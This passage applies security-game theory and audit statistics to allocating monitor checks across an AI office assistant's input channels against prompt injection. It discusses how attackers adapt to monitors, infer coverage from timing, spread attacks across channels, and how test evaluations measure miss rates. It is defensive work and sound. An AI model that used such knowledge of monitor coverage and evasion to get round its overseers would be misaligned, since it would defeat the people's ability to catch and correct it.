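An attack on memory yields 5 units if no memory writes are read at random and 1 unit if all of them are. Lowering the yield to the common value of 1.77 therefore requires reading (5 − 1.77) ÷ (5 − 1), or 81%, of memory writes at random. In the original algorithm, one guard covers one target. Channels don't fit that rule, because covering 1% of tool outputs takes ten times as many checks as covering 1% of memory writes. Treating each of the 150,000 messages as a separate target solves this, because one check then covers one target.

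Targets outside the final group get no coverage. Kiekintveld and colleagues show that guarding a target doesn't help if the attacker already finds it too unattractive to strike.

ORIGAMI stops when the guards run out or when some target reaches 100% coverage. For the office assistant, memory would reach 100% coverage at 87,500 random reads a day, almost three times the spare budget. Further reads couldn't reduce the attacker's best yield below 1, because the strong monitor misses some attacks even when it reads every note. To reduce the yield further, the firm would need a better monitor or a limit on what a false note can do.

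Some security games are much harder to solve than this one. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) proves that the difficulty depends essentially on which combinations of targets the defender can cover. An air marshal who flies out has to fly back, so the two flights must be covered as a pair, whereas the firm can check any combination of messages.

### Why the selection has to be random

If the firm covers 37% of peer messages by reading the first 7,333 each day, an attacker who discovers this can wait until the evening, when coverage is zero and the yield is back to 2.5. The calculation holds only if each message has the same 37% chance of being checked, regardless of when it arrives or who sent it.

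The simplest method is a separate random draw for each message. The total number of checks would vary from day to day, but usually by no more than a few hundred out of 30,000, so a small reserve is enough.

Random selection conflicts with the advice to read the riskiest messages first. If the firm treats new senders as risky, a thief can write from the hijacked account of a supplier the firm has dealt with for years. That message gets only the coverage given to messages that look safe, however closely the firm checks new senders. The firm can still favour risky-looking messages, but it should calculate yields using the coverage of the safest-looking message an attacker could produce.

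The detection rates may not hold against an adaptive attacker either. Defences that did well on fixed tests have failed against attacks tuned to them, and Kim and colleagues argue that static filters encourage attackers to write inputs that stay just below the threshold. If attackers learned to avoid the office assistant's cheap monitor completely, every channel's yield would double, raising the attacker's best yield from 1.77 to 3.53. The best division of the budget would stay the same, because the channels' relative yields wouldn't change.

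### Airports and air marshals

Security forces have used schedules of this kind. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes two systems. In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR to decide which inbound roads get checkpoints and which terminals get dog patrols. In October 2009, the US Federal Air Marshal Service began piloting IRIS, which assigns marshals to international flights.

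The airport's earlier schedules show why people shouldn't make the random choices themselves. Officers had rotated the checkpoints and added some variation, but they never put one in the same place two days in a row. Anyone who saw a checkpoint on a road therefore knew the road would be clear the next day.

In simulations with the airport's own figures, three dog teams scheduled by the game-theoretic method outperformed six teams assigned uniformly at random, scoring 1.11 on average against −1.47. However, the simulated attacker always knows the schedule and chooses the best target, just as the method assumes. Uniform random patrols would look better against an attacker who didn't do this.

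Evidence from real use is weaker. Checkpoints detected 30 drug offences in 2008, compared with four in the 15 months before ARMOR, but the number of checkpoints also changed. Jain and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from those counts. They didn't try a long comparison of old and new schedules, partly because attackers respond to what they observe, so alternating schedules would change the behaviour being measured. They consider the continued use of both systems perhaps the best evidence of their value, but this shows only that the agencies found the schedules practical, not that the schedules stopped any attacks.

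### Inspection games and Colonel Blotto

Two related kinds of game fit different parts of the monitoring problem.

In an inspection game, an inspector with a limited number of visits tries to catch someone breaking a rule, as in arms control or tax auditing. The inspector mainly chooses when to check rather than where. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a version in which the other side can count the visits and may break the rule several times. The game ends when the inspector catches a violation.

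Suppose an inspector can make one visit over two days, and a violator loses as much by getting caught as they gain by succeeding. The inspector should visit on the first day with probability one third. A probability of one half would be too high, because a violator who sees the inspector visit on the first day can safely break the rule on the second. At one third, the violator's expected gain is the same whether they break the rule on the first day or wait for a chance on the second.

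The office assistant's firm has the same problem if its checks run out at four in the afternoon and someone notices, so it should spread the checks over the whole day. Von Stengel also proved that the inspector's best schedule in this model depends only on the remaining time and visits. This is useful for a monitor that misses attacks, because the inspector doesn't need to know whether earlier violations succeeded.

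In a Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel proposed in 1921, both sides divide their forces among several battlefields at the same time, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. In one version, each player divides a fixed number of soldiers among three battlefields, with no battlefield getting fewer than the one before it. With six soldiers each, the best choice is to put two on each battlefield. With more than 12, any fixed split can lose to some other split, so the players have to randomise.

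Blotto fits the flood of decoys described earlier better than it fits a single malicious email, which doesn't have to outnumber anything to succeed. A firm that expects floods needs to consider both how much traffic an attacker can send and which channel the attacker will choose.

### The proposal for AI oversight

Kim and colleagues suggest using Stackelberg security games at three stages of an AI model's life. During training, an auditor would decide which human feedback to recheck, since a small amount of corrupted feedback can change a model's behaviour. Before release, an evaluator would divide reviewers among subjects such as coding and medicine. The evaluator should consider harm as well as the number of errors, because medical mistakes may be rarer than coding mistakes but more harmful. After release, a company would decide which models to trust with which tasks.

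Of the three, reviewing subjects before release is most like dividing checks among input channels. The subjects differ in volume and danger, and the reviewers differ in cost and skill.

This is a proposal without experiments. Kim and colleagues leave test environments to future work and list several problems to solve first. Payoffs are hard to estimate and may change quickly. Different kinds of reviewers make different mistakes, and the theory has no standard way to combine such reviewers. The ways a language model can fail are also open-ended, unlike an airport's fixed list of terminals. Dividing checks among input channels avoids part of this last problem, because channels are easier to list than failures, but the other problems remain.

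### Attackers who can't see the coverage

A stranger who emails the firm probably doesn't know how many peer messages the strong monitor reads, so planning for an attacker who does may seem wasteful. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) examines this objection by comparing the defender's best plan when the attacker observes the coverage with its plan when both sides choose at the same time.

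Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in security games, the best plan against an attacker who can observe the defender's plan is also an equilibrium plan against one who can't, provided the defender can always choose to cover fewer targets than a schedule allows. Single-message checks meet this condition. In games generally, the two plans can differ. The result applies to an unobservant attacker who still reasons well about what the defender will do, not to a spammer who sends the same email everywhere. Against that spammer, the original fixed division remains slightly better.

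Attackers may also learn more than the firm expects. A strong check takes about five seconds, so someone who controls another agent could time the assistant's replies to estimate what share of peer messages get one. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about audits of training data. They accept that attackers rarely know the whole policy, but assume full knowledge to be cautious, because a policy that still works when some of it leaks will probably work when less does.

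### Damage estimates that are wrong

Errors in the damage estimates matter more against an adaptive attacker than against a fixed threat. If the firm has underestimated the damage an attack through one channel could do, an attacker who knows the true damage will target that channel.

Suppose the damage in one channel is really twice the estimate, and the firm doesn't know which channel it is. These are the attacker's best yields in the worst case:

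| Division | Attacker's best yield if the estimates are right | Worst case with one estimate too low by half |
|---|---|---|
| Equal yields | 1.77 | 3.53 |
| Original fixed-threat division | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 20% of each channel | 4.20 | 8.40 |

Equalising the yields gives the best worst case of any division, because doubling the highest yield does the least harm when that yield is as low as possible. But the original division does better if the underestimated channel is memory, where it holds the attacker to 2.5 units because it already reads every note.

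Attackers care about their own gains rather than the firm's losses. Korzhyk and colleagues describe three targets that are equally attractive to the attacker, though the defender gains more from catching an attack at some than at others. With one guard, the best plan still covers each target a third of the time, because the coverage depends on the attacker's gains.

The running example assumes that the attacker gains as much as the firm loses. That assumption suits a stolen payment but not a deleted calendar, from which a thief gains nothing. If thieves are the main worry, the firm should estimate what each channel is worth to a thief.

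How hard a channel is to reach also matters. Sending the assistant a false peer message may require breaking into another agent first. If that effort reduced the attacker's yield by one unit, attacking through peer messages would yield only 1.5, even if the firm never read them at random. The firm could then move those random checks to other channels, which would reduce the attacker's best yield from 1.77 to about 1.65. Signing peer messages could therefore free up checks by making this channel harder to attack.

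The firm can also plan for several types of attacker at once by giving each type its own payoffs and a probability, as ARMOR allows. Korzhyk and colleagues warn that the algorithms they knew of for

such games were practical only when the games were small, but a game with four channels and two or three types of attacker is small.

### Attackers who don't choose well

Real attackers make mistakes, follow habits and copy each other, but the guarantee for the office assistant doesn't depend on their being clever. No channel yields more than 1.77 units per attack, so an attacker who chooses badly can only do less damage. In exchange, the firm gives up some chances to exploit bad choices. For example, it loses an extra unit a day against the original pattern of attacks.

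The firm may be able to do better if attackers make predictable mistakes. Jain and colleagues report that ARMOR's schedules generally performed very well against people playing the attacker in laboratory tests. The players' choices also followed patterns that an improved schedule might exploit. A firm would need a good record of past attacks before relying on such patterns, and attackers might change their behavior once it stopped working.

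### Attacks spread over several channels

The equalising rule assumes that each attack uses one channel. An attacker who can use several at once is a bigger problem for the theory. Korzhyk and colleagues found that when the attacker can hit more than one target, the best plan against an observant attacker is often no longer an equilibrium plan against an unobservant one. The usual model also assumes that the total damage is the sum of the damage from each target. According to *Additive Security Games* (2022), games without this assumption have been studied much less.

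Even simple addition changes the best division. Suppose an attacker sends one attack through each of the four channels:

| Division | Total damage from one attack in each channel | Highest yield in any one channel |
|---|---|---|
| Equal yields | 5.8 | 1.77 |
| All memory writes and all peer messages | 4.0 | 2.00 |

Reading all the memory writes and peer messages uses exactly 30,000 checks. This allocation does much better than equal yields against the combined attack and only a little worse against a single-channel attacker. Against the original fixed pattern, it loses 44.5 units a day instead of 43.1. A firm that expects coordinated attacks might reasonably prefer it.

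Some attacks work only if every part gets past the monitors. A thief might plant a note with a false account number and then send a peer message to confirm it. At the coverage that equalises yields, the note gets past both monitors about 18% of the time and the message about 35%. If the monitors' errors are independent, the note and the message both get through about 6% of the time.

That figure is too optimistic if each part looks harmless. A monitor that reads the parts separately may have almost no chance of recognising either one, and more coverage wouldn't help much. The payment check described earlier is a better defence, since it can compare the account number with the firm's records wherever the parts came from.

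### Repeated attempts

A high detection rate can give false confidence if an attacker can keep trying. A monitor that catches 90% of attacks has only a 35% chance (0.9^10) of stopping ten independent attempts in a row. The office assistant's two monitors together catch only about 56% of attacks in tool outputs, so at least one of ten would almost certainly get through.

The attempts may not be independent. If a thief sends ten copies of one email, the monitor may well give them all the same score. Ten different emails give the thief more chances to find a version that works. The random choice of which messages to read is independent in both cases.

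What the firm does after catching an attack matters more than a few points of detection. In von Stengel's game, the first detection ends the game. If the firm could do the same by shutting out an attacker after the first detection, it could expect this many successful attacks before then:

(1 − detection rate) ÷ detection rate

At 90% detection, an attacker who is shut out when first caught averages 0.11 successes, compared with one in ten attempts if the attacker can continue. At 56% detection, the average is about 0.8, compared with 4.4 in ten attempts. Over ten attempts, shutting out the attacker at 56% detection therefore leaves fewer successes than raising detection to 90% and letting the attacker continue.

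This works well for a peer agent or an employee's account, which the firm can suspend, but badly for email, because a thief can get a new address in minutes. The firm can make new addresses less useful by looking for what successive attempts have in common, such as the account number the thief wants paid.

### When detection deters

Deterrence means that an attacker doesn't try at all. It requires the expected gain to fall below zero:

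expected gain = chance of success × gain − chance of getting caught × penalty − cost of trying

In the example from Kiekintveld and colleagues, the attacker gains 30 from an unguarded target and loses 10 at a guarded one, so the attacker expects a loss if the target is guarded more than 75% of the time. Without the penalty of 10, the attacker would expect a gain at any coverage below 100%.

The necessary detection rate can be very low when the penalty is large. A detection rate of about 2% should deter an employee who could steal $1,000 through the assistant but would lose a job worth $50,000 if caught. The cheap monitor alone catches 50% of attacks in user input. But deterrence works only if employees know that the firm is monitoring them and believe that it will act.

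That makes it useful to announce the coverage, though not the individual random choices. In von Stengel's model, an inspector who commits to a random schedule known to the inspected party can keep that party acting legally as long as inspections remain. If neither side commits, the inspected party breaks the rule some of the time.

Someone who sends a malicious email anonymously faces almost no penalty, and spends almost no money or effort if a language model writes the message. The firm should therefore value checks on email only by the damage they prevent.

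Research on nuclear smuggling also separates detection from penalties. *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* (2011) concludes that partial inspection may sometimes be enough to deter terrorists from hiding a bomb in a shipping container. The result depends on a threat of severe retaliation, and Shan and Zhuang (2014) object that terrorists may not believe it. A firm that threatens to prosecute anonymous emailers has the same credibility problem.

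### Whether attackers really switch routes

The case for equalising yields depends on attackers changing channels in response to monitoring. Criminologists call this displacement. The best evidence on it comes from fields where people have been evading controls for much longer than they have been attacking AI agents.

Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, studied a customs reform in the Philippines. The government tightened enforcement against one method of avoiding import duties, but only for shipments from some countries, so shipments from the others served as a comparison. Importers used the targeted method less, and many switched to another. Yang couldn't rule out that total avoidance stayed the same.

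Displacement was greater for products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* explains that this is consistent with a fixed cost of switching, which is worth paying only when enough money is at stake. Thieves who want large payments from the office assistant are therefore more likely to find a new channel than people making mischief. Importers also have good reason to learn customs rules because they deal with customs repeatedly. Someone who emails thousands of firms once has less reason to learn about any of them, so the Philippine result may overstate how many of the firm's attackers would switch.

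Displacement also depends on whether another route is open. *Smuggling and Border Enforcement* (Kim and Tajima, 2023) argues that walls and patrols can reduce smuggling if officials at the legal crossings are honest. If smugglers can bribe those officials, the same measures only change the route. For the office assistant, the nearest equivalent of a bribed official is a peer agent that the firm trusts but a thief already controls. More checks on email would then push attacks towards peer messages without necessarily reducing the number of attacks.

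The Basel Institute on Governance's *How corruption helps drug traffickers adapt to strengthened border enforcement* (2025) describes something similar at the port of Rotterdam. Researchers used interviews and court cases to study how traffickers changed their methods, including their use of corruption, as enforcement grew stronger. Such evidence can show how traffickers adapt, but not how much of the traffic moved.

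*Popping the balloon effect*, a review of drug enforcement, argues that displacement is less extensive and less harmful than often claimed. It also suggests that where displacement happens, police can use it to push the drug trade towards places where it does less harm.

We can't tell from these studies what share of attackers would switch between an AI agent's channels. But the new division does better than the old one once about 5% of them switch, and the behavior of the Philippine importers suggests that the share could be far higher when the stakes are large. The firm can also use displacement to its advantage, as the drug review suggests. Under the new division, an attacker who gives up on the other three channels and tries user input does only 0.5 units of damage per attack, less than a third of the damage from an attack on any of the others.

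## Testing the allocation and revising it

The division that equalises attackers' yields gives user input no random reads, so after a month the only confirmed attacks in that channel will be ones the cheap monitor flagged. The records would look the same if the channel also carried hundreds of attacks that the monitor doesn't recognise, so someone may conclude that user input is fairly safe when it isn't.

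Counts of flags and blocks are easy to misread. Anthropic cites the blocks in about 10% of Gusto's auto mode sessions as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But a classifier could produce the same figure while blocking only harmless actions or missing most of the dangerous ones. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes the same problem with safety classifiers. Harm that a classifier misses passes as approved traffic, so it doesn't change the number of blocks.

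The firm can read a random sample of messages to help estimate how common missed attacks are, and it can plant its own attacks to help estimate what share its monitors catch.

### What random audits can estimate

The firm already reads random messages in three of its channels. To estimate how many attacks the cheap monitor missed, it can scale up the number that these reads found:

missed attacks = attacks found ÷ (coverage × strong monitor's detection rate)

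Suppose the strong monitor catches 80% of the attacks it reads, and these are the results after 30 days:

| Channel | Coverage | Attacks found by random reads | Estimated attacks the cheap monitor missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory writes | 81% | 10 | 15 |
| Peer messages | 37% | 9 | 30 |
| Tool outputs | 15% | 35 | 300 |
| User input | 0% | 0 | Unknown |

Random reads found almost the same number of attacks in memory writes and peer messages. But the firm reads less than half as large a share of peer messages, so the cheap monitor probably missed twice as many attacks there. These estimates are rough because nine finds in a month are consistent with a long-run average of 4 to 17. The monitor could have missed as few as 14 attacks in peer messages or as many as 58.

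Rare attacks take many reads to find. The chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − rate)^reads

The firm needs to read about 30,000 random messages to have a 95% chance of seeing something that occurs in one message out of 10,000. The number of reads needed is roughly three divided by the rate. If the strong monitor recognises only 80% of the examples it reads, the number rises to about 37,500.

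The firm estimates that the cheap monitor misses 2.5 attacks a day among 20,000 user inputs, or one in 8,000. Finding a missed attack with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 reads, or a month at 1,000 a day. If the firm took those 1,000 daily checks from the other three channels in the right proportions, the attacker's best yield would rise only from 1.77 to 1.78, a very small increase in exchange for evidence about a channel where the firm currently has none.

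If those 30,000 reads found nothing, the firm could be fairly confident that the cheap monitor misses at most 2.5 recognisable attacks a day in user input, which would do 2.5 units of damage. The same result would be less reassuring for peer messages, which have the same volume, because 2.5 missed attacks there would do 12.5 units of damage.

### Planting test attacks

To measure how often the strong monitor misses attacks, the firm needs messages that it already knows are attacks. It can write some, mix them into ordinary traffic and count how many its monitors catch. Random reads can't measure this, because an attack the strong monitor misses looks like a harmless message in the records.

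If a monitor catches 9 out of 10 test attacks of one kind, its true detection rate for that kind is probably between 60% and 98%, a range too wide to tell a good monitor from a mediocre one. Catching 90 out of 100 narrows the range to between 83% and 94%, and catching 360 out of 400 narrows it to between 87% and 93%.

The firm should test the whole arrangement, including the random choice of which messages to read. If it plants 100 attacks in peer messages, the cheap monitor should catch about 50 and the random strong checks about 15 more. If they catch only 45 in total, the plausible range for the true catch rate is 36% to 55%. That is well below the expected 65%, so something has probably gone wrong. The firm should be able to tell from the record for each stage whether the cheap monitor missed more than usual or the strong monitor cleared attacks it should have caught.

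Each channel needs its own test attacks. The memory attacks should include false notes that read like ordinary facts, since Dash and colleagues found that detectors often miss them. If the strong monitor caught only 40% of the notes that the cheap monitor missed, the ten memory attacks in the table would imply about 31 missed attacks instead of 15.

A planted attack must also be harmless if it succeeds. For example, a false invoice can name an account the firm owns. In its study of human reviewers, Anthropic changed only the text of the permission prompt, so the dangerous command never ran, even when a reviewer approved it. The firm should also keep the list of planted attacks where neither the monitors nor the reviewers can access it.

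The main weakness of this method is that the firm can plant only attacks that someone has thought of, so it still needs random reads.

### Traffic that nobody samples

Randomly sampled reads reveal nothing about traffic outside the sample. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a gap. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning runs, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. It considered these activities the riskiest because they can combine capable models with access to tools and sensitive systems. But it hadn't monitored every training run in which a model used tools, or all other use of models with tools.

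In August 2026, OpenAI said it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, a stronger model, the requirement covers all use with tools. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it extended the monitoring and strengthened its research systems. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A firm that finds an unmonitored channel will likewise probably need a larger budget, or have to take checks from channels it already covers.

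OpenAI reports in its account of how it detects misalignment that by October it was evaluating its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a system. Recorded incidents are especially useful tests because they don't depend on anyone's guess about what could go wrong.

A simple safeguard for the office assistant is to compare the monitors' records with a separate log of everything the model receives. If the model receives 170,000 messages a day and the monitors' records include only 150,000, the firm needs to find out where the other 20,000 come from before it refines how it divides the budget.

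### Greece's border tests

The checks that catch the most attacks today are often different from the ones the firm learns the most from. Greece faced a similar trade-off in the summer of 2020, when it reopened its borders to tourists but could test only about 17% of arriving households for COVID-19. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues) describes Eva, the system that chose which travellers to test from August to the end of October.

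Every household filled in a form at least a day before arriving. Eva used these forms and recent test results to group travellers into types by country, region, age and gender, and updated the types weekly. Each day, it estimated the infection rate for every type. This was difficult because only about two travellers in 1,000 were infected and some types had very few recent tests. Eva therefore used a statistical method that combines a type's own results with information from other types.

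Eva then gave each type a score based on both its estimated infection rate and the uncertainty in that estimate. As a result, some tests went to types that didn't look especially risky but had little recent data. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues explain in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* that if Eva had tested only the riskiest types, within a few days it would have had no recent results for types with moderate infection rates, and a sudden rise in one of them could have gone unnoticed.

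Laboratories took 24 to 48 hours to return results, so Eva also accounted for tests still in progress. Otherwise, it might have used a second day's tests to find out what the first day's results were about to show.

During August and September, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. In October, arrivals fell and the share of travellers tested rose from about 18% to 31%, which reduced the ratio to 1.36. Choosing whom to test matters less as the share tested grows, and it would not matter if everyone could be tested.

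Bastani and colleagues also compared Eva with policies that chose travellers according to published case counts, deaths or positive-test rates in their home countries. Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as these policies at the peak of the season, and 1.09 to 1.14 times as many in October. The published figures poorly predicted infection among travellers without symptoms. Four models that used them to identify high-risk countries had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.52, where 0.50 is random guessing. A firm that relies on published attack rates instead of auditing its own traffic could similarly misjudge which channels are riskiest.

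Greece didn't run a random testing programme alongside Eva, so Bastani and colleagues weighted Eva's results according to each traveller's chance of selection to estimate what random testing would have found, much as the office assistant's firm scales up its audit results. These comparisons don't separate the value of exploratory tests from that of better targeting, so a firm can't use them to decide how many checks to set aside for learning. Attackers might also deliberately move to the channel with the fewest checks, which infections don't do.

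### Learning from tax audits

In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) examined more directly what an auditor gives up in order to learn. Working with the IRS, they simulated different ways of choosing tax returns to audit. They used returns from the agency's random research audits for 2006 to 2014, so they already had the audit results for every return. Each year, a selection method could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns. Results arrived after a delay, so choices for 2008 could use results only from 2006. The method also had to estimate the average underpayment across all the returns, including those it hadn't selected.

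The researchers repeated the simulation 20 times on different subsets of the data. In this table, bias is the average error in the estimated underpayment, and spread is how much that error varied between runs.

| How the method chose returns | Tax recovered over nine years | Bias | Spread | Audits that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
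| 10% at random, the rest by prediction | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Random draws that favour risky returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Choosing tax returns entirely at random gave a reasonable estimate but recovered less than a third as much tax as following the predictions. Choosing a tenth of the returns at random reduced revenue by only about 5% and cut the bias by more than half. The size of that revenue loss is uncertain because the confidence intervals for the first three methods overlap.

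The method in the third row, which Henderson and colleagues developed, groups returns by predicted risk. It picks risky groups more often, then chooses a return at random within the group. Each return's chance of selection is known, so the method can correct for favouring risky ones. If a return had a 2% chance of selection and its audit finds $1,000 of unpaid tax, it represents 50 similar returns and $50,000 of unpaid tax. This correction removes nearly all the bias, but a few unlikely selections can change the estimate a lot, which explains the large spread. Setting a minimum chance of selection for every group reduces the problem.

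A tax authority may need an unbiased estimate for legal and policy reasons, but the office assistant's firm mainly needs one that is usually close. The typical error, combining bias and spread, is about 10% for the mixture with a tenth of the audits at random, 19% for following the predictions alone and 31% for the weighted draws. The simple mixture is probably better for the firm, as long as the firm keeps checking for groups where the estimate is consistently wrong.

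The firm shouldn't copy the 10% figure, though. About 47% of the random tax audits found an underpayment of at least $200, so 60 random audits would find about 28. Sixty random reads of the office assistant's messages would almost certainly find no attacks. The firm should decide how rare an attack it wants to be able to find, then calculate how many random reads that requires.

#### When past checks train the next monitor

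The first method in the table was biased because it learned only from the returns it had chosen to audit. Suppose its model wrongly predicts that a group of taxpayers owes nothing. The method then audits few of them and gets little evidence that could correct the prediction. With more audits, the model improves for the taxpayers it already rates as risky but stays wrong about the rest.

The office assistant's cheap monitor could develop the same problem. Each day, the strong monitor confirms 14 attacks that the cheap one flagged and fewer than two that it missed. If the firm retrained the cheap monitor on all confirmed attacks, the kind it misses would make up only about a tenth of the training data, even though they are half of the firm's attacks. The firm can correct for this by giving more weight to attacks that random reads found, using the same scaling as in its audit estimates.

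The IRS partly avoids this problem by training one of its main selection models only on random research audits. This keeps the bias of past choices out of the model but discards what the agency learned from its other audits. Henderson and colleagues found that including non-random audits improved their predictions.

Following the predictions still recovered the most tax. Henderson and colleagues suggest that errors in the predictions and changes in the returns from year to year led the method to audit a wide variety of taxpayers, much as deliberate exploration would have. They warn that this may not happen with a larger population and budget. A firm shouldn't rely on its monitor's errors as a substitute for deliberate exploration.

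They also tried favouring returns whose predictions were uncertain, as Eva did with traveller types. The best version chose more high-income returns, where the predictions were less precise, but it recovered $42.4 million, no more than following the predictions did, and had a bias of 15.3%. More checks can reduce uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, but some cases stay hard to predict however many similar ones the firm has seen. If a firm can't tell which kind of uncertainty it faces, a fixed number of random reads in each channel is safer than sending checks wherever the estimates are most uncertain.

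### Two tests of auto mode

A firm may also have to judge tests that someone else ran. Anthropic published two outside evaluations of auto mode in August 2026, and both show how much a headline figure can leave out.

In Apollo Research's test with synthetic attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. During a two-week pilot, Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. On a separate set that Anthropic had not seen, the stronger classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

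The 7% covers both sets, including the attacks Anthropic had studied, so the miss rate on entirely new ones may be higher. Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks Apollo used, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. It also doesn't report whether the stronger classifier blocked more harmless actions, so the lower miss rate isn't necessarily an improvement. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses.

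The new misses matter too. If the old classifier missed 12 attacks out of 100, the changes would catch six of those but miss almost two of the 88 it had caught. A firm that tests a revised monitor only on past failures would count the six gains without noticing the new misses.

In the second evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tested prompt injections against several coding agents. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with a comparable automatic review, let through 5.83% of the attempts.

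With no successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence, if all the attempts were independent. But ten runs of one scenario are probably very similar. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the limit is about 4%. For an agent that receives 20 such attacks a day, a 0.4% rate would mean one success every 12 days, and a 4% rate would mean almost one a day. The 4% limit is the more cautious guide to new scenarios, because repeating an old scenario shows little about attacks that the test didn't include.

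Even the 4% limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had tuned the test attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't one of the models in the reported results. An attacker who can practise on the current system may do better. That same month, an outside researcher reported successful attacks that weren't in the test.

The test also shows very little about what auto mode adds. With its checks turned off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against the latest Claude models, so the monitors had almost nothing left to stop. To measure a monitor's contribution, a firm needs attacks that often succeed without it. It should run its planted attacks on a test copy of the assistant with the monitors off, then use the successful ones to test the monitors.

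### A routine for revising the division

The firm should keep these records for every channel:

| Record | What the firm can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Messages the agent received and messages the monitors processed | Whether any traffic escapes monitoring |
| Each message's chance of a strong check, and whether it got one | How to scale up the attacks that random reads find |
| The reason for each strong check: a flag, a fixed rule or a random draw | Which finds it can use to estimate missed attacks |
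| Each verdict, with the versions of the agent and monitors and the threshold | Whether a change in results came from the firm's own updates |
| Planted attacks, and the stage that caught each one | The current detection rate |
| Harm that someone discovered without the monitors | What the monitors missed |

The last record is valuable because it doesn't depend on the monitors. If the finance department discovers ten fraudulent payments in a year and the monitors had flagged six of them, the monitors caught 60% of the frauds that finance noticed. Ten cases give only a rough estimate, but it comes from real attacks.

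Changes such as a new model, a new tool, a different memory system or different write access to a channel should prompt a new division of the budget before any results arrive. Each can alter how readily the assistant obeys an attack or how much damage the attack does.

Other changes will show up in the monthly results. The firm expects to find about nine attacks a month in its random reads of peer messages. If nothing has changed, it will find 16 or more in only about 2% of months, so it should investigate a count that high. With similar limits in four channels, it would investigate a false alarm about once a year. The firm also expects to catch about 65 of 100 attacks planted in peer messages and should investigate if it catches fewer than 55.

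A rise in attacks doesn't by itself change the division that equalises yields, because that division depends on damage and detection rates. But if attackers keep choosing one channel when the firm estimates that all the yields are equal, they may have found that it yields more than the firm thinks. The firm should then recheck its estimates for that channel and consider whether the total budget is still large enough.

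Suppose planted attacks show that the strong monitor catches only 40% of the memory attacks that the cheap one misses, instead of 80%. With the strong monitor reading 81% of notes, an attack on memory would then yield about 3.4 units instead of 1.77. Reading every note would lower this only to 3.0, which is still more than an attack on peer messages would yield with no random reads. Only a better monitor or limits on what notes can make the agent do would further reduce the yield from memory attacks.

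Automatic alarms can speed up the process, but they may not react to rare attacks. Sandoval and Topcu built an alarm that uses a safety classifier's internal activations to estimate how often the classifier is wrong. They tested it by adding ten new kinds of harmful content to ordinary traffic, one at a time, at a steadily increasing rate. The alarm detected all ten kinds in every run, but by the time it went off, the added content made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. For the office assistant's peer messages, that would be 2,300 a day. An alarm like this could catch a large campaign early, but it probably wouldn't detect an increase from two attacks a day to 20.

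Their rule for accepting repairs is more widely useful. After an alarm, people or a trusted model label a sample of recent traffic, and the system uses part of it to update the layer that corrects the classifier's verdicts. It accepts the update only if it still catches about the same share of harmful content and blocks about the same share of harmless content as before, measured on examples not used in training. If no update passes within the labelling budget, the next step is to retrain the classifier. In their tests, 79 of 100 episodes ended with an acceptable update and no retraining. The firm can apply the same rule whenever it changes a threshold or a monitor, testing the change on both old and new planted attacks.

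The allocation also needs a rule for urgent cases, since a monthly review is too slow for an attack in progress. When OpenAI's system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The office assistant's firm could use the same rule to hold all payments while the assistant keeps answering questions about the calendar.

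Between these events, the firm should not adjust the division every time a count changes. A drop from nine finds one month to five the next is well within what chance would produce. Small errors in the estimates do little harm, and constant changes would make it harder to tell whether attackers or the firm's own adjustments caused a new result. A review every three months, using all the data since the last major change, is probably often enough if nothing triggers one sooner.

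Several signs suggest that the routine is failing. The most obvious is a channel with no confirmed attacks and no random reads. Another is a month in which so many flags came in that they used up the checks reserved for random reads, because that month's estimates will rest on very little evidence. If the monitors catch nearly every planted attack for months while finance keeps finding frauds they missed, the planted attacks have become too easy or too familiar. If most of the harm that employees report came through a channel the firm hadn't listed, the firm should revisit its list before moving any more checks.
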